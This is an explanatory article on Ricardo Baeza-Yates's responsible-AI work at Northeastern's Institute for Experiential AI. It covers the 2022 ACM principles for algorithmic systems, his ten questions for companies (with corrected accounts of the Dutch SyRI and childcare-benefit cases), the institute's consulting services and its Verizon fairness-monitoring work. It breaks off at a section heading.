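# Ricardo Baeza-Yates at Northeastern's Institute for Experiential AI

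## Baeza-Yates, the institute and the nine ACM principles

Ricardo Baeza-Yates is a Chilean computer scientist who directed research at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI from January 2021 to March 2025. He became known for his work in web search. He and Berthier Ribeiro-Neto wrote *Modern Information Retrieval*, a widely used textbook on search, and from 2006 to 2016 he was a vice-president of research at Yahoo Labs. He opened Yahoo's European laboratory in Barcelona and led teams of up to 150 people, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Researcher Ricardo Baeza-Yates to lead the new BSC AI Institute* (2025). He then spent four years as chief technology officer of NTENT, a Californian company that worked on semantic search, which matches the meaning of a query as well as its words.

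Baeza-Yates's post at Northeastern was part-time. In 2024 he wrote on his website that he spent the rest of his time consulting for start-ups, companies and international non-profits, "particularly in responsible AI". The institute also sold advice in that field, but a company could have received his advice in those years without being a client of Northeastern.

Baeza-Yates next became director of the new AI institute at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Spain's national supercomputing centre, in May 2025. He left at the end of August. The centre described the decision as agreed and gave "unfulfilled mutual expectations" as the reason, according to its announcement in AIwire, *BSC to Begin Search for New AI Institute Director* (2025). He has been a part-time professor at KTH in Sweden since September 2025, according to his *Brief Curriculum Vitae*.

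### The institute and its idea of AI

Northeastern University launched the institute in October 2019 with $50 million. It planned to hire up to 30 faculty members, who would join experts already on the staff to form a group of up to 50 people from fields as different as computing, law and materials science. The group would work on problems in health, security and sustainability. From the beginning, the institute also planned to develop technology with the employers who take Northeastern's students on work placements.

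The first executive director was Usama Fayyad, a data scientist who had founded Yahoo's research laboratories. In Northeastern University's *Northeastern names Usama Fayyad to lead Institute of Experiential Artificial Intelligence*, Fayyad said he used to talk of "pragmatic AI" and "hybrid AI" but had come to prefer "experiential AI", by which he meant AI with humans in the loop. Such systems hand part of their work to a person, who supplies a judgement or corrects an output before the process continues. The Institute for Experiential AI treats this as a permanent feature of good systems, not a stopgap until the machines improve. People help the software where it falls short, and their interventions are worth recording because they capture human knowledge.

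Baeza-Yates (2023), in *An Introduction to Responsible AI*, reversed the phrase "human in the loop". He wanted people to be in charge of the process and the computer to be in the loop. The change is about authority. A clerk who approves whatever a credit-scoring tool recommends is in the loop, and so is a worker whose corrections train a chatbot, but neither decides very much. One of his examples was a bank that lets an automated tool decide loan applications without a person having the final say. He complained that when the tool turns someone down, people blame the tool and not the bank.

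It is hard to tell how far this set him apart from his employer. In *Responsible AI*, the slides for a June 2023 talk in Vienna, Baeza-Yates (2023) defined experiential AI as "AI with humans in control, not in the loop". On the same slide, he listed human-in-the-loop as one of two marks of AI that works in practice. He seems to have accepted the engineering and objected only to a phrase that makes the person sound secondary.

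Cansu Canca, a philosopher, directed the institute's Responsible AI Practice, the consulting team that advises, trains and audits outside organisations (Northeastern University, *What do corporations need to ethically implement AI*, 2024). The practice's method came from her own AI Ethics Lab, as Baeza-Yates acknowledged. Baeza-Yates worked on the research side, though much of his research also took place inside companies. Asked about his current projects in *On Responsible AI. Interview with Ricardo Baeza-Yates* (Zicari, 2022), he mentioned applied work at various firms on topics such as fairness, explainability and privacy, and said that confidentiality kept him from giving details.

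### "Ethical", "trustworthy" or "responsible"

Baeza-Yates uses "responsible AI" to mean building and using AI so that the institutions behind it answer for its ethical, legal and technical effects. The systems should benefit people and the environment without overriding human agency, discriminating or wasting resources. He told Zicari that the work also includes identifying the people "with real executive power" who are accountable when a system goes wrong. Others call much the same programme "ethical AI" or "trustworthy AI", labels he has argued against for years.

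He objects to the first because being ethical requires value judgements and intentions, and present AI systems are not moral agents. Calling them ethical, he argues, credits them with something that only people can have.

Baeza-Yates thinks "trustworthy AI" is a worse term. He wrote that if someone a hundred years ago had sold plane tickets under the name "trustworthy aviation", buyers should have been worried, because something that works doesn't need the adjective. AI systems sometimes fail, so asking users to trust them is misleading. In the interview with Zicari, he wanted attention to shift from a system's accuracy to its errors, the false positives and false negatives, because those are what harm people. In his Vienna slides, he adds that the label puts the burden on users, who have to decide whether to trust the system.

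Baeza-Yates accepts that responsibility is a human trait, which would seem to rule out "responsible AI" along with the other two terms. He defends the term because the legal system has extended responsibility from people to institutions. In this extended sense, "responsible" describes the machine's owner rather than the machine, and he argues that an institution should be responsible for bad uses of AI.

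This argument isn't enough to justify Baeza-Yates's preference for "responsible AI". If that phrase can be short for AI whose owners act responsibly, then "ethical AI" can be short for AI whose owners act ethically, and he allows that both "ethical" and "trustworthy" can apply to the human element in the process. People call banks trustworthy without supposing that a bank has a mind. So the objection that these words describe human traits can't decide between the three labels. His appeal to law is a bit stronger, because courts and regulators hold companies responsible every day and have much less of a procedure for finding one unethical.

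The point about the burden is stronger, and it doesn't depend on which traits a machine can have. But a defender of "trustworthy" could reply that the word means deserving trust, and that a system earns trust through evidence that it works, which is what Baeza-Yates wants makers to supply. He also told Zicari that nobody can trust a system whose output is not correct 100% of the time. That standard would rule out trusting doctors, who sometimes misdiagnose, and planes, which occasionally crash, yet people trust both because of their record. Perhaps his view is strongest as a complaint about advertising that offers a reassuring word in place of a record.

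The Institute for Experiential AI did not adopt his vocabulary. It lists trustworthiness together with responsibility as "fundamental pillars" of its vision, and even his own Vienna slides include a table he made in 2021 in which the goal of transparency is to "improve trustworthiness". Nevertheless, in *Responsible AI & AI Governance*, his slides for a February 2026 workshop in Washington, he repeated the case against both terms in almost the same words (Baeza-Yates, 2026).

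### The nine principles

On 18 October 2022 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, issued nine principles for algorithmic systems in its *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*. The argument about burden also appears there in a footnote, where Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022) urged designers to produce sufficient evidence that a system is reliable, rather than leave users to trust it without any, and gave "trustworthy AI" as an example of the wrong approach.

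ACM's US and Europe Technology Policy Committees wrote the principles jointly, and the society's Technology Policy Council released them (ACM, 2022). Baeza-Yates and the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews were the lead authors. The credits list eight other people for important contributions and fifteen more for comments and other help. Baeza-Yates held his Northeastern post at the time, but the principles are ACM's, not the institute's.

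The nine principles cover more than AI. They apply to a hand-written scoring rule that ranks job applicants as much as to a neural network. The table summarizes each principle and gives its nearest match among the seven in an earlier list, the ACM US Public Policy Council's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017).

| 2022 principle | Definition in brief | Nearest match in 2017 |
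|---|---|---|
| 1. Legitimacy and competency | Designers have the competence, explicit authorisation, domain expertise and scientific basis for the system, and those it affects widely regard them as legitimate. | None |
| 2. Minimizing harm | Everyone involved is aware of possible errors, biases and harms; organisations routinely assess impact and mitigate harm. | Awareness; part of validation and testing |
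| 3. Security and privacy | Good security and privacy practice runs through every phase of the system's life. | None |
| 4. Transparency | Developers document how they chose and tested data and models, and make it easier for third parties to run tests. | Data provenance; part of validation and testing |
| 5. Interpretability and explainability | Managers give information on the procedures an algorithm follows and on the specific decisions it makes. | Explanation |
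| 6. Maintainability | Evidence of soundness, including test results and a log of errors, accumulates over the system's whole life; models get retraining or replacement as needed. | Part of validation and testing |
| 7. Contestability and auditability | Regulators encourage ways to question outcomes and seek redress; managers keep records that let auditors replicate results. | Access and redress; auditability |
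| 8. Accountability and responsibility | Organisations answer for decisions made by the algorithms they use, even if nobody can explain in detail how the results came about. | Accountability |
| 9. Limiting environmental impacts | Systems report estimates of their environmental impact, and their carbon emissions are reasonable for the accuracy the context requires. | None |

The 2017 list began in January as a statement by ACM's US policy council. In May it became a joint statement with the society's European council, according to *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), a post by ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI). It mainly concerned bias. Owners should know about possible biases, describe where the training data came from and test for discriminatory harm. None of the seven principles covers whether a system should be built at all.

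The biggest change from the 2017 list is the first principle, legitimacy and competency. It requires legal and ethical assessments to confirm that a system's risks are in proportion to the problem, and it requires the people with a stake in the system to understand what they could gain and lose. Projects with no clear scientific basis, such as software that infers personality traits from pictures of faces, should not be deployed. Under the 2017 list, the nearest obstacle to such software was the duty to validate the model, which a vendor would meet only after building it, if at all. Baeza-Yates and Matthews want an organisation to consider legitimacy and competency before it implements anything.

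Baeza-Yates seems to have brought this idea with him. The 2021 table in his Vienna slides already opens with "Legitimacy & Competency", which covers ethical, legal and scientific validity as well as administrative competence and knowledge. The ACM wording is that designers should "be widely regarded as socially legitimate" by the stakeholders a system affects, but it leaves unclear how widely and who is supposed to find out.

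The principles on the environment and on security and privacy were also new. The 2017 principles mentioned privacy only as a reason to withhold information, not as a duty. Some of the older principles became stricter. Concerns about privacy, trade secrets or people gaming the system can still justify restricting access to qualified individuals, as they could in 2017, but Baeza-Yates and Matthews added that nobody should use them to limit third-party scrutiny or to excuse developers from admitting and repairing errors. The sentence holding institutions accountable for decisions they can't fully explain is almost unchanged. The new version adds responsibility for the whole system as deployed and, once problems are found, a duty to document the remedy and the circumstances that would justify switching the system off.

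The principles leave a good deal to judgement. The two lead authors recommend sorting systems into tiers by impact, with more transparency required of those that put lives at risk or decide on things like hiring, housing and credit. This is in some tension with Baeza-Yates's criticism of the EU's AI Act. He told Zicari that risk is a continuous variable and that the Act's four risk categories do not really exist, though the ACM text doesn't fix the number of tiers or the boundaries between them. He and Matthews also write that the best way to set up a system "is rarely the one with maximum accuracy", because a missed diagnosis can be much worse than a false alarm, while in criminal justice a false positive may mean an innocent person in prison.

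The principles are not binding. Baeza-Yates and Matthews describe them as "inspirational" and leave liability to law and public policy. They doubt that market forces will get companies to weigh risks to other people when doing so conflicts with the companies' own interests, and conclude that governments need to require, or at least encourage, impact assessments and audits. In the dispute over terms, Baeza-Yates defends "responsible" on the grounds that the law will hold institutions to account, but in 2022 he was still calling for much of that law.

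ACM extended the list on 27 June 2023, after ChatGPT had brought generative AI (systems that produce content such as text, images and code) to public attention. The new statement adds four principles, on limits of use, ownership, control of personal data, and correctability, according to ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023). It also adapts four of the 2022 principles: transparency, contestability and auditability, environmental impact, and security and privacy. It keeps the original wording of the other five, including legitimacy and competency.

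## Deciding whether and how to build an AI system: ten questions for a company

A company that wants to follow the nine ACM principles has to know when each one applies. To address this, Baeza-Yates divides the life of a system into five stages in his February 2026 workshop slides: idea, design and development, operation, "when it fails" and "when it harms".

The principle of legitimacy and competency applies at the idea stage, when the company uses a risk impact assessment to set out the system's dangers and benefits. During design and development, the team validates and tests the system, perhaps in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no damage. During operation, it uses monitoring tools to catch problems such as data drift, when the inputs stop resembling the training data. If the system fails, contestability and auditability apply, and the tool is an algorithmic audit. If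 it causes harm, accountability and responsibility apply, and the matter goes to court. Other principles, such as maintainability or security and privacy, apply between the idea and the failure.

The five-stage sequence is more orderly than the ACM statement, in which Baeza-Yates and Matthews gave a fixed place only to the first principle and wanted the other eight addressed in every phase, as far as necessary to minimise harm. A company that took the stages literally might not consider contestability until something went wrong, and by then it would have no records to audit.

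Baeza-Yates turned the sequence into questions in his 2024 keynote to Python developers at PyCon DE, *Ten Key Questions that a Company Should Ask to have Responsible AI*. He already had a list of ten in February 2022, eight months before ACM issued the principles, but the keynote version draws on them. He admitted to the audience that the number ten was arbitrary. He seldom said what should follow if the answer to a question is "no", so readers often have to infer it from the principle behind the question.

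### Benefit, science, authority and expertise

The first question is whether the system would benefit society or only make its owners rich. It rests on the principle of legitimacy. Baeza-Yates himself said that a company shouldn't build a system unless it can show that the benefits are much greater than the dangers, even if it loses money by stopping. He also counts wasted electricity against a project, so the question draws on the principle on environmental impact too.

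His main example conflates two Dutch affairs. He told the audience that SyRI, a tax office system, had accused 26,000 families of fraud, mostly falsely. He said that a court ruled it illegal in 2020 and ordered compensation, and that the government resigned the following January. But the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment developed SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), according to the Asser Institute's *Curtailing the surveillance state* (2020). The government used it to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court found that the law behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared that the law had no binding effect.

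The families were affected by the other affair, which concerned childcare allowance. A parliamentary committee found in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) that the Tax and Customs Administration took an "all or nothing" approach to errors in parents' claims and wrongly branded many parents as deliberate fraudsters. The tax authorities also used an algorithm to create risk profiles of applicants, with nationality as one factor, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines*.

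In November 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). It called the processing of applicants' dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper" (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). The government had resigned over the same child benefits scandal in January 2021 (DutchNews.nl, *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal*, 2021). The compensation came from a cabinet decision about the allowance, not from the SyRI judgment.

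Nobody has a firm count of the victims. DutchNews.nl reported at least 10,000 in 2021. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. A month later, Baeza-Yates's *The Limitations of Data, ML & Us* (2026) still listed the dates of the SyRI lawsuit under the heading of childcare benefits.

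The mix-up matters because a company can learn different things from the two affairs. The SyRI judges weighed a legitimate aim, preventing fraud, against people's privacy and found the balance unfair. In the childcare affair, much of the damage came from the rules around the algorithm. The law had no hardship clause, and officials ran the allowance as a mass process that took little account of individual circumstances. An impact assessment of the risk model alone would have missed most of these problems.

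Self-driving cars are a harder case for the first question, because Baeza-Yates accepts that they will kill fewer people than human drivers do. But he says that some of the people they kill would have been in no danger before. He expects many of these people to be vulnerable, such as a child or an old person, and many of those saved to be irresponsible men. He had already used these two groups in his Vienna slides to illustrate an ethical impact assessment. He asks where the right balance lies and says he doesn't have the answer.

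Much depends on whose risk the cars reduce, and Baeza-Yates gives no figures for this. If they reduce everyone's chance of dying on the road, including that of children and old people on foot, then nobody has much of a complaint in advance, even though the eventual victims will be different people. If they make driving safer and walking more dangerous, they move risk from people who chose to drive onto people who didn't, and fewer deaths overall don't justify that to pedestrians. Baeza-Yates assumes something like the second case. A company could find out which case applies by estimating the risk for each group separately before it counts the lives saved.

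Baeza-Yates's second question asks whether the system rests on a proven scientific fact, or at least a reasonable hypothesis. This is also part of legitimacy and competency, and if the answer is "no", the company shouldn't deploy the system. He attacks software that infers criminality, sexual orientation or political views from faces. One researcher predicted political views with about 70% accuracy, which Baeza-Yates attributes to spurious correlations with features such as beards and earrings.

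He goes further and asks why anyone should use other people's data to predict your behaviour. A bank may refuse a recent graduate credit because young people are risky on average, and he sees no scientific basis for the claim that "we can average people". But that argument would also rule out medical trials, which apply averages from some patients to others, and a dyslexia screening game that Baeza-Yates worked on himself, which judges a child by patterns in other players' results. A better objection to the bank is that a refusal seriously harms an applicant who would have repaid, whereas a mistaken dyslexia alert leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist.

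Question three is whether the people building the system are authorised to solve the problem. Baeza-Yates guessed that an engineer in the Dutch case had asked nobody, or "maybe only the manager". The public record suggests the opposite. SyRI had its own legislation, and the Dutch House of Representatives committee described overzealous politicians demanding action on childcare fraud. Officials on both projects could have answered "yes" to this question, but they still acted unlawfully.

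His French example fits better, but he is wrong about who made the decision and who had the power to make it. According to the judgment of the Tribunal administratif de Marseille (2020), the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur voted in December 2018 to test facial recognition gates, supplied under an agreement with Cisco, at one high school in Marseille and one in Nice. The judges annulled the trial because supervising pupils is the job of the heads, and the region had exceeded its powers even if the schools agreed. The region never ran the trial, because it lacked authorisation from the French data protection authority. In his version, the two schools decided to install surveillance cameras, and a court ruled that the decision belonged to the mayor, not the heads.

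The corrected story better shows why his question matters, because the region had no authority over this decision even though it was the larger body and was responsible for maintaining the buildings. In a company, a senior manager who approves a system may likewise lack the authority to do so. If the answer is "no", the remedy is to stop until whoever has the authority decides.

The region couldn't rely on consent. Baeza-Yates said that informed consent to cameras in a public space is impossible. The judges made the narrower point that a signed form doesn't show free consent when the people signing are under the school's authority. An employer who wants staff to agree to monitoring has much the same problem.

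Question four is whether the company has the right experts, including experts in the field where it will use the system. This is the competency half of the first principle. For example, the dyslexia game reached 81% accuracy in Spanish with 4,000 users and 90% in English with 1,500. A linguist would point out that the two tasks differ because Spanish spelling matches pronunciation almost exactly and English spelling much less so. To a computer scientist, the results look like a mistake because more data should help. A company that answers "no" should hire or consult the experts it lacks, or leave the problem to someone else.

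### Proportion, bias and thresholds

Baeza-Yates calls the next three questions technical, but question five, whether the solution is proportional to the problem, is as much legal as technical. The Marseille judges faulted the region for not showing that badges, combined with ordinary video surveillance if necessary, would be inadequate. The ACM authors list proportionality both under legitimacy and among the trade-offs. If the solution is not proportional, the company should choose a simpler method or collect less data.

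His July 2026 slides include a good example of the simpler method. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending, has 137 features and is about 65% accurate. A linear model with two features was about 67% accurate. The difference is within the margin of error, so the extra 135 features don't seem to have improved accuracy.

In question six, Baeza-Yates asks whether the company has checked for bias and is at least not amplifying it. The principle is minimising harm. He locates bias in three places, so a team that inspects only its training data will miss two of them.

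The data come first. Baeza-Yates recalled that during the pandemic, officials tried to predict students' exam scores instead of holding the exams. Public-school students do worse on average than private-school students, so the system followed a real pattern but unfairly lowered the predicted scores of good students at public schools.

Bias can also come from the objective, the quantity that developers tell the system to maximise. Baeza-Yates gives the example of food delivery riders in Bologna who sued their platform because they felt its system discriminated against them. As he tells it, they had no obvious trait in common, such as sex or skin colour, but none of them could work at night, in some cases because they had children or other dependants. He says the company then changed the objective to give more daytime work to riders who could only work by day. Because he made mistakes about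 the Dutch and French cases, the story is safer as an illustration of the mechanism than as an account of the ruling. The mechanism is plausible, since a company can leave every sensitive attribute out of its data and still reward a kind of availability that parents don't have.

The third source is the feedback loop between a system and its users. Suppose a shop has 1,000 products that match a search and shows three. Customers can only click on those three, and the system treats the clicks as evidence of what people want. It then shows the same three more often, which makes them more popular, and sellers of the other 997 never get a chance to show that anyone would buy from them. His remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing less popular items to learn how they do, though he concedes that this loses money.

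Baeza-Yates told a questioner that developers can mitigate bias but not remove it, partly because they often don't know what the unbiased value would be. Some biases affect only people with a particular combination of traits, such as women from one region, and stay hidden until somebody complains. His Vienna slides list the input, the algorithm and the output as places to intervene. He thinks a company must intervene if the system may harm people, but he is much less worried about web advertising.

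The company should also ask what it is comparing the system with. People are biased too, and less consistent than software. In the same slides, Baeza-Yates cites research by Kleinberg and colleagues, who found from almost 760,000 New York cases that replacing judges' decisions with machine predictions could have cut crime by 24.7% without jailing more people. A biased system can still be better than the staff it replaces, though its errors fall on the same people every time.

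Question seven is whether the way the system works fits the problem, including whether it relies on arbitrary thresholds or hard-to-justify categories and whether it treats all errors as equally bad. The question is based on minimising harm and on the ACM's advice against judging a system by accuracy alone. Baeza-Yates would refuse to enter a lift that works 99% of the time, but he would enter one that fails 1% of the time if failing means that it stops.

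He gives no method for setting a threshold, but decision theory has a standard one. The calculation here is an illustration and not his, though it borrows its ratios from his keynote. Suppose a system gives each case a calibrated probability *p*, so that 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 really are positive, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, or miss. Acting on a case has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. So acting is better when

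*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Baeza-Yates quotes the English judge William Blackstone's rule that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold for accusing someone is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 0.91. Suppose 100 benefit claimants each score 0.8. If each missed fraud counts as 1 unit of harm, accusing them all would wrong 20 people, for a total harm of 200, while accusing none would miss 80 frauds, for a total harm of 80. An investigator should therefore accuse none of them, even though most are guilty.

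A doctor told Baeza-Yates that it was acceptable to see ten healthy patients to avoid missing one who was ill. If a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a patient is 1/11, or about 0.09. The common default of 0.5 is right only when the two errors are equally bad, so it is far too high for detecting illness and far too low for making an accusation.

Someone still has to choose the ratio in the formula. Baeza-Yates also quotes Benjamin Franklin, who thought it better for 100 guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. That ratio would raise the threshold to 0.99. The formula fails if the scores aren't calibrated, so a company has to test their calibration on real outcomes.

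Baeza-Yates wants a system to answer "I don't know" when it isn't sure, and under the ACM principles a person should step in when confidence is low. That is sensible, but in the keynote he set the cut-off at 0.8 confidence, shortly after warning developers about arbitrary thresholds. If a patient has a 15% chance of illness, the system is 85% confident that the patient is healthy, so his rule would let it say so, even though at the doctor's ratio this patient needs a follow-up.

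His later research deals more directly with the harm errors cause. In the July 2026 slides he describes a training method, developed with a co-author, that includes a matrix of medical risks so that the model avoids dangerous misses. On four sets of medical images, it reduced critical errors by 20.0% to 92.4% compared with leading methods. A company that answers "no" to question seven should decide how harmful each kind of error would be before it tunes anything.

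### Law, explanation and redress

Question eight is whether the system is secure, safe, private and compliant with the law. It matches the principle on security and privacy, with legal compliance added, and a "no" should block the release. Baeza-Yates expects it to be easy because the company's lawyers will insist on it. The Dutch government lost the SyRI case even though it had lawyers and a law written for the purpose, which suggests that the question is not so easy.

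He is more interested in harmful systems that a law on AI might not cover. In Britain, faulty accounting software led the Post Office to accuse about 900 postmasters of fraud, and by his account four of them killed themselves. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare records with averaged income data and issued 470,000 wrong debts between 2016 and 2020. Neither system used machine learning. He concludes that regulation should apply to any software that can do such harm, because otherwise a company could avoid it by calling its model "very sophisticated statistics".

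In question nine, Baeza-Yates asks whether users are fully aware of the system's impact on their lives and whether they need explanations. The question is based on interpretability and explainability. He points to Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which generally gives people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and other laws, but in the first two cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

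In the keynote he argued that this right to contest creates a need for explanations. The article as he reproduces it in Vienna contains no duty to explain, and on the next slide he says only that a company using machine learning "may need to explain". In practice he is surely right, because it is hard to contest a refusal without knowing the reason for it. But "users" is the wrong word, because officials, not the Dutch parents, used the risk model. A company that answers "no" should inform everyone the system assesses and give them a person to talk to.

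Question ten, which covers contestability and accountability, is whether the company can handle complaints and audits, with a log of everything the system does from design to deployment. Facebook blocked the page of the French town of Bitche because a model trained on English classified its name as an insult, and the town waited three weeks for a correction. If the company can't handle complaints and audits, it should build the log and a complaints procedure before launch, since it can't reconstruct the records afterwards.

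Keeping records doesn't determine who is responsible when a system causes harm. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with a bicycle. Uber settled privately with her family, and the backup driver, who was badly paid and had been watching a video, was held legally responsible. Baeza-Yates thinks Uber and the driver were both partly responsible. To meet the accountability principle, a company would have to decide in advance which manager would be responsible for a crash.

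### Who measures the benefit, and who can say no

The first question is the most important, but Baeza-Yates gives the least guidance on how to answer it. He wants benefits "much more" than dangers but doesn't say how to measure either, or how to judge a system that helps many people a little and ruins a few. He also doesn't say whether the company should compare its system with doing nothing or with the current practice, a choice that would change the answer for self-driving cars. Two honest teams could therefore disagree about the same product, and a team with a bonus at stake could reach almost any conclusion.

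One of Baeza-Yates's objections to the EU's AI Act is that a company assessing its own risk has a conflict of interest and will fool itself into choosing the lowest category. The ten questions are also a self-assessment, with the same conflict, and no outside body checks the answers. In Zicari's interview, he suggested an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would approve potentially harmful systems after three phases of studies with real people.

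Money can distort the answers even without a profit motive. Dutch agencies justified fraud work with business cases, and the money they recovered gave them an incentive to look for more fraud "even where none existed", according to *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a later inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives. A company with a profitable product has at least as strong a reason to conclude that its benefits are large. Baeza-Yates and Matthews ask for a clear governance process for deciding when to design and deploy a system, but Baeza-Yates doesn't say there or in the keynote who inside the company can stop a profitable project.

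## Setting up responsible AI in a company and auditing its systems

Ten good questions are of little use in a company where nobody has the job of asking them. Canca's consulting team at Northeastern, the Responsible AI Practice, sold help with this. Members of the team explained each service in the Institute for Experiential AI's *A Make or Break Year for Responsible AI* (2024). A year later much the same services appeared in a brochure, the Institute for Experiential AI's *Ready to Deploy AI Responsibly?*

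### From a maturity assessment to training

A client that didn't know where to begin would start with the maturity assessment. The consultants reviewed how ready the organisation was for responsible AI and looked for gaps in its "people, processes, and playbooks". The client then received an action plan recommending what to build, buy or implement. Neither document explains how the practice scored maturity, so an outsider can't tell whether two companies with the same gaps would have got the same advice.

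The next service was governance, which the institute wanted clients to have in place before adding any responsible AI tools to their existing work. The consultants studied the company's culture, values, processes and principles, and wrote guidance, scorecards and roadmaps tailored to it. The main product, which Canca called the playbook, contains the guidelines and tools for taking every AI system through the same workflow, "with clear roles and responsibilities across the organization".

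This service comes closest to settling who can stop a profitable project. But Canca also said that the team based a client's strategy on the client's priorities and values, and neither document requires the playbook to give anyone a veto.

In his Spanish essay *Recomendaciones para una IA responsable*, Baeza-Yates uses "governance" in a more technical sense, covering the data, the models, the processes for training and evaluating them, and the running software with its logs. He cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who distinguishes three levels of governance as the development team's engineering, the design of the organisation, and outside certification. The practice's governance service worked mainly on the design of the organisation. Baeza-Yates prefers to arrange governance by time, in the five stages from idea to harm, and he expects that a company with good governance will need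 fewer audits.

Clients could buy an analysis of a single product or project. Tomo Lazovich, then a senior research scientist at the institute, said the team studied how a machine-learning system behaved, how it affected users, and the processes around it, so that the client could catch problems early and prepare for future laws. This service included bias audits, so the practice offered audits as prevention, whereas Baeza-Yates's five stages put the audit after a failure. He has not always limited audits to that stage, and told Zicari that a full audit was one way to find out whether an application might harm people.

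Training included company-wide sessions to raise awareness, targeted sessions for "responders", who flag issues and find the relevant guidelines and tools, and courses for senior managers on strategy and governance. Canca didn't want responsible AI handled only at board level, because that would create a bottleneck. A committee that meets once a month can't examine every model in a large company, so somebody on each team has to notice which ones need its attention. The practice also sold advice, including access to an outside ethics board.

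### Puzzle-solving in Ethics

The institute's responsible AI framework is based on Puzzle-solving in Ethics (PiE), a method developed by Canca's lab, according to her university profile, Northeastern University's *Cansu Canca*. AI Ethics Lab's *The PiE Model* dates the method to 2018, four years before ACM issued its nine principles. These services are therefore unlikely to have originated as an application of those principles, although Baeza-Yates was a lead author of the ACM list and directed the institute's research.

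In February 2022, Baeza-Yates told Zicari that the institute complemented PiE with an ethics board, algorithmic audits and a registry of AI systems. The services listed in the 2024 article and the 2025 brochure do not include the registry.

Each of the method's four parts corresponds to a service. The "roadmap", which assesses an organisation and plans what it needs, corresponds to the maturity assessment. The "strategy", which sets up procedures and structures for recurring ethical issues, corresponds to governance. The other two parts are the analysis of single products and the training of "first-responders".

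Canca treats ethical questions as puzzles because people often don't know the right decision at the start and have to work it out. She told Northeastern University that in this approach "you don't just make the value judgment, you turn it into a design action". To give an example that isn't Canca's, suppose an employer wants to give its staff wearable devices that detect early signs of illness. An ethicist would first state the conflict between the employees' health and their privacy, then use arguments from moral and political philosophy to decide which claims matter most. Finally, the ethicist would work with engineers and doctors on a design that respects those claims, perhaps one that sends the results only to the employee's own doctor.

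Much of this agrees with the ACM principles. Like Baeza-Yates and Matthews, Canca wants teams to consider ethics before they build anything and throughout development. She also wants them to involve experts from the field where the company will use the system. Her lab gives a technology's potential benefits as much weight as its risks, which fits the ACM requirement to weigh benefits against harms.

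The principles of Baeza-Yates and Matthews set conditions that a system should meet, so an outsider can inspect a finished product and find, say, that it has no log of errors and no estimate of its carbon emissions. PiE is a method of reasoning, and it is much harder to tell from a finished product whether its makers reasoned well about a puzzle. Canca's AI Ethics Lab presents PiE as going "beyond principles, ethics codes, and ethics reviews" and as a move away from "ethics policing" by reviews and approvals, whereas Baeza-Yates wants more approvals, from an agency like the one that licenses medicines. The lab still uses principles, and its *PiE Model* includes a tool called the Box for organising them and evaluating technologies.

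The two approaches differ most on refusing projects. Under ACM's first principle, a company should drop a project that has no scientific basis. In a PiE analysis, the consultants detect a product's ethical puzzles and "find solutions for them". The method doesn't rule out abandoning the product, which is sometimes the right solution. But a consultant hired to find solutions will probably be slower to conclude that none exists than an examiner who has a list of conditions and the power to reject the product. On this evidence, the services were Canca's method with some of Baeza-Yates's concerns added, such as audits and an outside board.

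### Monitoring fairness at Verizon

The telecommunications company Verizon was one of the institute's clients. Baeza-Yates described the work at Northeastern University's *Responsible AI in Practice Summit* on 13 February 2025, a few weeks before he left his post. According to Northeastern Global News, he said that Verizon had asked for help implementing AI responsibly, and that the institute had created a method for monitoring fairness as part of the company's risk-assessment framework.

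A risk assessment before launch checks a system once, while monitoring means continuing to compare its results between groups of people as it runs. At the same summit, Wael Mahmoud, a machine-learning lead at Airbnb, gave a reason for monitoring: populations shift, so a fairness constraint that works now may not work in a few years.

Baeza-Yates added that the tool's effect depends on who uses it and whether they get the support they need. "It's not just the workflows, it's the people," he said, asking what their roles were and what skills they needed. An alert that errors for older customers have doubled does no good if the employee who sees it can't interpret the figure or has no authority to pause the system.

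Little else about the project is public. The Institute for Experiential AI's page, *Verizon Communications*, has one sentence on the project, about helping Verizon to "integrate Responsible AI into its innovation roadmap". Readers must fill in a form there to get the full case study. The institute hasn't said publicly which systems the method covers, which groups it compares, how large a gap calls for action or whether Verizon has changed anything as a result.

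Verizon's *Responsible AI Program* (2024) lists five principles: governance, respect for privacy, respect for human rights and responsibility to society, technical robustness, and transparency. A dedicated team oversees the programme, with support from specialists in privacy and human rights. The document doesn't mention Northeastern.

Verizon's five principles overlap with ACM's on harm, security, privacy and transparency. But Verizon doesn't promise customers a way to contest an automated decision, and it doesn't mention outside audits or AI's environmental impact. The closest it comes to ACM's legitimacy principle is giving employees a role in considering "the risks, impacts and benefits", and it doesn't say it would stop a project if the risks outweighed the benefits. Verizon warns that its list doesn't cover every AI issue, so it may address these matters elsewhere.

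### Auditing a disability insurer's model

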